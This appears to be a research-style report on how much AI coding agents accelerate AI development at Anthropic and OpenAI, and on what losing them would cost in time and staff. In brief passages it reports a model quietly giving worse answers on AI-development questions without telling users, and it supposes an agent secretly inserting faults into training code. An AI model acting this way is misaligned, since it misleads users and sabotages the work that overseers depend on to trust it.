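Research also depends on chips, so its pace rises by less than researchers' productivity does. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold rise in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and a 2.5-fold rise, Kwa's central estimate, makes it about 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise in labour. This helps reconcile Kwa's argument with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling. It also means that an eightfold rise in code would less than double the pace of research, even if every line is useful.

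### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

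The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique also used to score school tests. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer fits all these numbers together, so not every model has to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

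For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, and one with an ability of 160 scores 73%. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.4 points of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 7. A few mislabelled questions can therefore shift the estimate of a model's ability a lot once models have nearly solved a benchmark. METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

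To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the best models' scores by date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

before the break: score = S + b₁ × (t − t₀)
after the break: score = S + b₂ × (t − t₀)

The break comes at time t₀, when the score is S, and the acceleration is the growth rate after the break, b₂, divided by the rate before it, b₁. For a break in October 2025, METR found a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's graph shows growth of about 29 points a year since then, which implies about 15 points a year before. In one year, Anthropic made as much progress on this index as in the previous two.

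Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the result from Kwa's model, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate. Kwa used code output from the spring, METR used benchmark scores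 up to October, and the exponents that connect labour to research are informed guesses.

The interviews and staff surveys are consistent with a large effect but can't establish its size. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR calls these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. If staff really were 12 times as productive, research would be about 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, which is above the top of METR's range.

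Staff also told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, and little from AI working alone. Researchers had seen only "signs of life" of AI contributing autonomously to the most important parts of training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, quotes one researcher who said promising discoveries came from how easy it was to give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Faster engineering can therefore help researchers choose better ideas, a benefit that is hard to capture in an estimate based only on hours saved.

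### Other explanations for the faster progress

The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours says that almost every version came out near 2. When METR compared Anthropic with models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

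The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At that rate, the index would rise about 21 points in a year, so the jump would account for about 8 of the 29 points. dprkay's version, a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the graph well. The public data contain too few models to choose between these descriptions.

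Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index is only the part of the evidence that METR could publish, and that METR relied more on the rest. This may well be true, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, has a better reply for outsiders. Tadepalli checked the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced that METR was right.

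Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to benefit from a change in training methods. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

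This explanation fits the lower ratio for all developers. It also weakens the argument that AI deserves credit because a research breakthrough or a burst of hiring could have started the acceleration but not sustained it for a year. OpenAI's faster progress also lasted. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to the acceleration in October 2026. By then Claude could work on code for hours at a time, which makes a large contribution from AI plausible but doesn't show that it was 80%.

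Greater spending could also explain some of the change. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter article by an OpenAI employee, describes objections from sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. One objection is that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which in Greenblatt's formula raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If compute had been growing at that rate all along, it would help explain the earlier rate of progress but not why the rate increased.

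Hyperdimensional replies that companies use compute for more than training. They have also greatly increased the compute they use to run models, including the agents that write code and analyse experiments. METR's statement doesn't rule out this increase as a cause. But agents need compute to run, so the compute used to run them partly explains how AI accelerated research.

A company that gives up agents could use the freed chips for experiments. If agents had been using a tenth of its chips, its experiments would get 11% more compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would raise the pace of research by about 5%, which makes up for only a small part of the lost labour.

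### Redactions and Anthropic's own account

Outsiders can't settle these disputes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis.

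Anthropic has reason to estimate the factor because its safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this definition and argues that Anthropic had already reached the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

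Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up factor was still below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report considered a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic, in its latest filing to go public, says it has now crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

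Anthropic had reasons both to understate the acceleration, since crossing the threshold commits it to stronger security, and to overstate it, since fast progress appeals to investors. Its statements have nevertheless moved closer to METR's estimate over time, so an acceleration well below METR's lower figure of 1.3 now seems unlikely.

### How much of it is training infrastructure

A benchmark score combines the effects of better training code, ideas and data, and more useful evaluations. METR published no figures for separate stages of training. According to the parts of the assessment that thezvi quotes, METR saw records that would help separate these effects, including records of improvements in data efficiency and in how fully the company used its chips. The public version leaves out the detailed results.

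By Amdahl's law, if AI made the whole process 1.7 times as fast by speeding up only infrastructure work, that work must have taken up at least 41% of the original time, because a 1.7-fold speed-up saves that much. If infrastructure work took up exactly half the time, agents would have had to make it 5.7 times as fast. But agents could also have produced the same overall speed-up by making every kind of work 1.7 times as fast.

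According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index also covers mainly tasks that a program or another model can grade, and Anthropic's version probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. The index measures finished models, so a company could fix its training failures twice as fast and see no change in the index if it was waiting for chips.

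## What would replace the agents if a company stopped using them?

A company that lost its usual coding agent would almost certainly replace it with another, and work would continue somewhat more slowly. Losing every agent would disrupt the work far more, because people would have to take over tasks they no longer do by hand, partly in code that none of them wrote. No AI company seems to have lost all its agents. The nearest evidence comes from staff surveys, companies that lost a single supplier, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

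### Five substitutes, from least to most disruptive

| Substitute | What the engineers still have | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | An agent of similar strength | Private code goes to an outside supplier, which can refuse or withdraw service |
| An older in-house model | An agent that runs on the company's own chips | It fails more often, especially on long tasks |
| An open-weight model | An agent that no supplier can switch off | It is usually weaker, and the company has to host and secure it |
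| Conventional automation with people | Test suites, schedulers, profilers, automatic restarts | People write and debug all the code |
| People alone | Their own knowledge | They also restart jobs and search for faulty machines by hand |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Human-only engineering means people working with conventional automation. A company would be left with people alone only if it lost its ordinary tools too, for instance because agents had written and maintained them and nobody else could repair them. The drop in manual repairs between Meta's OPT-175B and Llama 3 training runs gives an idea of how much those tools help.

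The order can differ between companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models stronger than any they sell. A leading developer might therefore do better with its own previous model than with a competitor's current one.

AI companies also can't count on a competitor's model for this work. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes. Some models also limit their help with AI development. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model at first gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user, according to 卜's *不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese news article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Anthropic apologised and made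 the restriction public, but still declines the requests it flags. An open refusal is easier for an engineer to work around than a subtly poor answer, which may end up in the training code.

### Why losing one model costs less than losing all of them

OpenAI's success rates give a rough idea of how much a company would lose by going back to older agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October 2026 and 23% in March. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the request for an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. The average time per task then depends on how useful the failed attempts are.

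| | If failed attempts do half the work | If failed attempts are useless |
|---|---|---|
| October's agents | 79 minutes | 127 minutes |
| March's agents | 99 minutes | 169 minutes |
| No agents | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |

If failed attempts do half the work, switching to agents from seven months earlier makes the task take about 25% longer, and giving up agents altogether makes it take 2.3 times as long. If failed attempts are useless, the older agents save only 11 minutes, so a company that fell back on them would lose most of the benefit. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for coding, where an engineer can often keep part of a failed attempt. It is less likely to hold for diagnosis, where a wrong explanation can mislead the engineer.

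In kernel work, the gap between the best model and the others is larger, and the others are close together. On D2K-Bench, GPT-6 Astra beat the experts' kernels, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 all scored between 0.5 and 0.6 times the experts' speed. The choice of substitute would therefore matter much less than the loss of Astra. Written design guidance brought Opus 4.8 and Sol much closer to the experts, so a company could recover a good part of the loss by having its kernel specialists write down what they know.

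Anthropic's staff polls support the same conclusion. If the twelvefold gain that The Indian Express reports were accurate, going back to Mythos 5 would halve output, and losing all AI would cut it to a twelfth. The polls are weak evidence, but if staff exaggerated the gains from both models by the same factor, only the estimated loss from giving up all AI would be too large. For example, if the real gains were fourfold with the newer model and twofold with Mythos 5, going back to Mythos 5 would still halve output, but losing all AI would cut it to a quarter.

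### What could remove several models at once

Suppose a company can use three suppliers, each of which is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. A single cause that stops all three for one day a year would add more than 2,700 times as much downtime. Using several suppliers therefore protects well against ordinary outages, and the remaining danger comes from whatever the suppliers have in common.

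If a security rule cuts a company's training cluster off from the internet, engineers there lose every outside model at once, though they could still run an in-house or open-weight model on the cluster. A failure of the company's own chips or network would stop the in-house and open-weight models but leave the outside services running. A company that keeps one substitute outside its cluster and one inside can still use one of them after either event.

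A shortage of capacity could spread from one supplier to the next. If a supplier that handles 5% of requests fails, the others need about 5% more capacity. If a supplier that handles half of requests fails, the others need twice their capacity, and may have to turn customers away or slow service for everyone.

Only a few events would stop a company from using open-weight models as well. A law could forbid language models in AI development, or the company could lose trust in all of them. If it discovered that an agent had been inserting faults into training code, it would have good reason to suspect older agents trained in a similar way, and might keep all of them away from the code until it understood the problem. These cases are less likely than an outage or a contract dispute, but changing supplier would not solve them.

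### What OpenAI's staff would give up

The median respondent in OpenAI's staff survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question about giving up the team's computing power was 30%, OpenAI reports. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people answered. Because the questions were separate, the answers don't show that anyone would give up both.

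Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with frontier agents are worth as much as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.67 times as valuable. The compute answer can be converted with Greenblatt's formula. If agents multiply the value of labour by m, a team that keeps them and loses 30% of its compute breaks even when

m^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

which makes m about 1.34. The two answers would agree if labour had a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.55, a plausible value for a company where chips are scarce. The respondents may also have found it easier to imagine a smaller team than a smaller share of the cluster.

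Both figures are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, perhaps partly because of the question's wording. Someone who gives up "frontier" agents might still have older ones, so some respondents may have estimated the effect of going back to last year's model and others the effect of losing all AI. The answers may also understate the harm from a long withdrawal, because a team can put off difficult work for three months but not for two years.

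In OpenAI's smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. If the 28 were a random sample, the true share would be between 82% and nearly 100%. But the poll didn't measure how strongly they preferred it, and neither option was human-only engineering, because the engineer came with an AI model. The researchers were also choosing one more helper to add to the colleagues they already had. A new engineer takes time to train and can work on only one thing at once, whereas a researcher can run a dozen copies of a model the same afternoon.

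Preferring a model to another person is different from thinking the model can do that person's job. In an Anthropic survey, according to METR, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. The two results can't be compared directly because the models and companies differ, but a team could easily prefer an agent to a tenth engineer and still need the other nine.

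Answers to hypothetical questions like these are useful mainly for ranking options. They strongly suggest that OpenAI's researchers regard agents as more than a minor convenience. They can't establish how many hours of work people would have to take over, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished, and nobody at OpenAI had recently spent three months without agents.

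### When OpenAI restricted its own models

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are a partial natural experiment. On 20 July, after a security incident involving its agents, the company shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter controls. OpenAI reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, and most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards.

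The restriction that began on 7 August applied only to Astra-class models, and other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra-class models lost. Based on OpenAI's percentages, if Astra-class work started with 100 chips, it lost about 59 and the other models gained about 50. Those 50 chips were a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to about 384, or only 2%. Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips, and there was enough other work to use most of the chips they lost.

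In July the controls affected a service that many workloads shared, and use fell sharply because those workloads had no alternative. In August the controls affected one class of model, and most of the chips were running other work within a week. Similarly, a company might switch quickly to another model if its coding agents lost one, but use agents less if they lost something they all need.

However, the figures measure redirected compute, and the engineers kept their coding agents. A substitute agent may also be worse than the one it replaces, whereas a chip is equally fast whichever model it trains. OpenAI counted the chips in use but did not estimate the value of the replacement experiments.

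### Companies that lost a supplier

Several companies have lost access to a coding model, usually because of a dispute with a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, according to AI Central, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after OpenAI employees used Claude for internal benchmarking.

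The case closest to training infrastructure is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose engineers lost access to Claude through Cursor in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* quotes an email in which co-founder Tony Wu told staff "We will take a hit on productivity" and said the loss would force the company to develop its own coding products. The email included no estimate of the hit, and was sent too early for anyone to have measured it. Cursor also offered other models, so the engineers did not have to go back to writing everything by hand.

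SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, bought Cursor in August for $60 billion. OpenAI then announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?* reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, so the change meant little for most of them.

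Some companies are switching by choice. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* describes two of Anthropic's largest customers trying to reduce their employees' use of its models. They presumably expect to save more money than they lose in productivity. A planned change over several months is also much easier than losing the agent without warning.

### Italy's ban and ordinary outages

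The only well-studied withdrawal that affected a whole country happened in Italy, where ChatGPT became unavailable for about four weeks from the end of March 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

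The two economists later extended their analysis to more than 36,000 users and no longer found the large drop. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the revised analysis found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks.

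The withdrawn tool was a chatbot that many programmers had used for only a few months. They copied code from it by hand, knew their projects without it, and could still use GitHub's Copilot. The near-zero effect in 2023 is therefore poor evidence of what would happen at an AI company in late 2026, where agents write most of the code. But the difference between experienced and inexperienced users suggests that a withdrawal may hurt people who had learned to delegate the right tasks and help those who had been accepting bad code.

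Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of what engineers lose when a coding agent is down. Even a careful measurement of a short outage would be hard to apply to a longer one. An engineer without an agent for three hours can review code, go to a meeting and hand over the waiting tasks afterwards, so they may lose almost nothing. After three weeks, they have no other work left to bring forward. A stalled training run can't wait even for a short outage to end, because its chips sit idle while people search for a fault that an agent might have found.

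### Do programmers lose the skill?

Some developers in METR's follow-up trial were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes this as reliance, but these developers may still be able to work without it. Experiments on skill give better evidence, and most find that AI can weaken learning, depending on how people use it.

In Anthropic's trial, engineers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a test, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that the engineers who engaged with the material tended to preserve their learning, while those who delegated the work tended to lose it. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions. The review also describes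 trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance, but they then did 0.42 standard deviations worse without it than people who had worked unaided. At that size, the typical AI user would do worse than about two thirds of the unaided group. The harm fell mainly on those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

In contrast, one experiment in the review, by Contractor and Reyes, found that among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it was easier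 to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone.

Using AI can greatly reduce how well programmers know their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students solved programming tasks with AI and 26 without. The AI group took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 24.1 for the other group. Right afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had produced, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% (one person) of the group without AI.

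Experienced engineers can forget individual lines of code as long as they know why a system is structured the way it is, which parts depend on each other and what people have already tried. They can learn all of this by reading and questioning an agent's changes, but may not if they only check that the tests pass.

These studies mostly test people who are learning something new, so their results are more worrying for junior engineers than for those who debugged training runs by hand for years before agents arrived. Data from Codeforces, a programming contest site, loosely fit this distinction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs that they were using AI in place of practice. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of this tended to improve more slowly, but the same pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of elite international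 contests. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so people who were improving slowly for other reasons may have used it more.

A company that has enough skilled people today could have too few in five years if its new engineers never learn to diagnose failures themselves.

### Could engineers recover?

The optimistic view is that human engineers could take over because they did this work recently. Meta trained OPT-175B in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024, and ByteDance ran jobs on more than 10,000 chips, all before agents could do much of this work. Many of the people who built those systems are still in the industry. Their methods are in published papers and public software, and the tools they built for restarting jobs and finding bad machines still work.

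A company without agents would also keep its main source of ideas, which is people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, Infobae reports, and one said that their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named. Losing agents would slow the testing of ideas much more than it would reduce the supply of ideas, although that may already be changing.

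The pessimistic view is that engineers' old skills no longer match the systems. An extreme case is a software product that OpenAI built over five months without any hand-written code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, says that agents wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and monitoring tools, in an estimated tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. If OpenAI stopped using agents, it would still have the code, but people would have to maintain a system that nobody on the team had written.

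Training systems are probably less extreme, because people wrote their older parts. But at the rate Anthropic reported for its typical engineer in the spring, eight times that of 2024, a team adds as much code in three months as it used to add in two years. Suppose agents have added 500,000 lines to a training system, and an engineer can read 200 lines an hour closely enough to change them safely. Reading all of it would take one engineer 2,500 hours, or more than a year of work. If the faults in the first month without agents involved only 4% of the code, reading that part would take a manageable 100 hours. But the engineers can't know in advance which 4% it will be, and they may have to read it while the chips sit idle.

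Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. Researchers also now rely less on human support teams, so if a company like this stopped using agents, it would have to rebuild that support when its engineers needed it most.

A company that stopped using agents could probably still complete a single large training run. Its engineers would concentrate on one model, freeze most of the code and accept slower kernels, which is close to what Meta's and ByteDance's teams did in 2024. They probably couldn't keep up all the smaller experiments, minor kernels, new training environments and internal tools that the company took on because agents made them less work, so it would first have to decide which of those to stop.

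## How much longer would human-only engineering take, and how many more people would it need?

An AI model project that takes 12 months with agents would probably take about 16 months with only human engineers. Finishing in 12 months without agents would require two to three times as many engineers, if the company could find them in time. These estimates are this reference's own calculations, which combine published speed-ups with assumptions about things that AI companies keep private. With different inputs, the delay ranges from under a month to about a year.

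### How slower engineering delays a project

Suppose engineering takes up a share f of the critical path today, with agents in use, and would take s times as long without them. The rest of the path, such as the weeks on the chips, stays the same. Then

time without agents ÷ time with agents = (1 − f) + f × s = 1 + f(s − 1)

The table applies this to a 12-month project with f = 0.3, so that engineering accounts for 3.6 months of the schedule.

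| s | Engineering without agents | Whole project | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.3 months | 12.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 2 | 7.2 months | 15.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 26.4 months | 14.4 months |

The share f has to come from today's schedule. Records from before AI will give a larger share, because engineering took longer then, and using that share counts the slowdown twice. In the second row, engineering without agents takes 7.2 of 15.6 months, or 46%. Putting that 46% into the formula would give 17.5 months instead of 15.6. In the third row, the old share is 68%, and the same mistake would give almost 45 months instead of 26.4. If only the old share, p, is known, Amdahl's law gives the ratio as 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

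Today's share is hard to estimate from the old one. In Kwa's model of Anthropic, if coding's share was 50% before AI, it could now be 17% or 83%. The value of f used here, 0.3, is an assumption. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time, which would help to estimate f more precisely.

The formula leaves out work that is not on the critical path today but would be without agents. Suppose a team spends two months on kernels while others spend four months preparing the data. If the kernels took 1.5 times as long without agents, they would still be ready before the data. If they took four times as long, they would take eight months and delay the project by four months.

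It can also overstate the delay, because a team without agents would skip the "Cadillac tasks". That team would have to write only the part of today's code that its models need, so s should describe only that part.

### Different values for code, kernels and diagnosis

Agents speed up the three kinds of training engineering by different amounts, so each needs its own s.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
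|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPU kernels | 1.5 (judgement) | 4 (judgement) | 10 |
| Diagnosis | 1 (judgement) | 1.7 (judgement) | 3.5 (judgement) |

The evidence is best for training code. The low value is what METR's follow-up trial measured for its returning developers, and METR thinks that result is probably too low. Several rough estimates point to a middle value near 2:

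- *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Agents have improved a good deal since.
- The 43% success rate of OpenAI's agents on research infrastructure gives a speed-up of 2.2 if failed attempts do half the work.
- The median speed-up of 3 in METR's survey falls to 2 if respondents exaggerated as much as the developers in METR's first trial.

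The high value of 4 comes partly from a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. In that version, an eightfold rise in output requires writing unimportant code 9 to 45 times as fast, but important code only 2.1 to 3.6 times as fast. These figures are illustrations more than measurements, because Kwa assumed the relation between the two speed-ups. Much of a company's core training code is important in this sense, because a silent error there can spoil a run. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several.

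For kernels, the high value is the rough factor of 10 worked out earlier from Meta's account of its own agent. The low value allows for the time people still spend building tests, choosing reference designs and checking results. The middle value is a guess between the two.

All three values for diagnosis are judgement calls because, as Chan and colleagues note, data on how well AI monitors and troubleshoots training runs are limited. The middle and high values come from the earlier example of an agent that is right 78% of the time, with slow checks for the middle value and instant checks for the high one. The low value of 1 would apply if most of the failures left for people were hardware faults that agents can't explain.

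The table combines these values to show how many months each kind of work would add to the 12-month project. It assumes that the 30% of the critical path is split into 20% for training code, 7% for diagnosis (including reruns) and 3% for kernels. The kernel share is small because teams can do most kernel work alongside other preparations.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
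| GPU kernels | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Diagnosis | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Total delay | 0.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |

The low and high totals are less likely than they may look, because each is correct only if all three values are wrong in the same direction. The high total also includes waiting for every kernel, though the company could launch with slower ones.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

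| Input | Range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| s for training code | 1.2 to 4 | 2.1 to 8.9 months |
| Engineering's share of the critical path | 15% to 45% | 2.0 to 6.1 months |
| s for kernels | 1.5 to 10 | 3.2 to 6.2 months |
| s for diagnosis | 1 to 3.5 | 3.5 to 5.6 months |

The estimate depends most on how much agents speed up work on training code, so a trial measuring this with current agents would improve the estimate more than any other single study. The second most important factor is engineering's share of the critical path, which a company could work out from its own project records.

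Diagnosis affects the schedule least, mainly because it is only 7% of the path in this example. But the chips may sit idle during diagnosis, so an hour's delay can cost far more than an hour spent writing code.

### How many people would keep the schedule?

If work divides perfectly and tasks take s times as long without agents, a team of N engineers that loses its agents needs N × s people to keep the same pace. For example, if tasks take twice as long, the team needs twice as many people.

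Real teams lose some of that to coordination. Suppose a team's output grows as N^λ, where λ is less than 1. Without agents, N′ people produce N′^λ/s, measured against a team with agents. Setting this equal to N^λ gives

N′ = N × s^(1/λ)

With s = 2 and λ = 0.7, the company needs about 2.7 times its present staff. The table gives the multiple for other values.

| s | λ = 1 (perfect division) | λ = 0.85 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
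|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.6 | 10 | 25 |

The formula stops being useful towards the bottom right, because no company could hire and organise 25 times its present staff. It would instead accept a delay or do less.

The value of 0.7 for λ is a judgement. METR's survey could have measured λ, because it asked about both extra time and extra people. For example, if a month's work would have taken one person two months without AI, or three people one month, λ would be 0.63. But the answers to the two questions were similar, which implies a λ close to 1, and that is hard to believe of any large engineering team.

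λ probably also differs with the work. Several people can write separate kernels without getting in each other's way. Ten engineers reading the logs of one failed run won't find the cause ten times as fast, and they still have to wait for the same reruns.

A company can hire only some of the extra engineers and accept part of the delay. With s = 2, λ = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the first extra engineers reduce the delay the most.

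| Increase in staff | Delay to a 12-month project |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 0.8 months |
| 169% | None |

Employing 50% more engineers would halve the delay. Eliminating the remaining 0.8 months would take another 69%, which few companies would think worthwhile.

### What OpenAI's survey implies

The median respondent in OpenAI's survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, a team of 100 with agents is worth 100/0.6 ≈ 167 without. The team would therefore need at least 67% more people to do without agents.

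This result doesn't depend on λ, as long as λ is the same for small and large teams, but the speed-up it is based on does. With λ = 0.7, the speed-up is 1.67^0.7, or about 1.43, so human-only engineering would delay the 12-month project by only 1.5 months.

The 67% figure could be a minimum. Some respondents may have named a staff cut they would readily accept, rather than the largest they would accept. Others may have imagined keeping older agents. A team that gives up 40% of its people can also keep the ones it needs most, while new recruits have to learn the code. But this assumes the respondents judged the value of agents correctly, and programmers have overestimated it before. The survey also covered the whole research organisation, not just the people who build training infrastructure.

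### What Anthropic's acceleration implies

METR's figures for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold acceleration with about 80% of it due to AI, provide a check. Without AI's share of the extra 0.9, progress would be 1.18 times the old rate, so a year of today's progress would take 1.9/1.18 = 1.61 years. If the 80% is instead applied on a logarithmic scale, it would take 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 years. Without AI, a project that now takes 12 months would therefore take 7 to 8 months longer.

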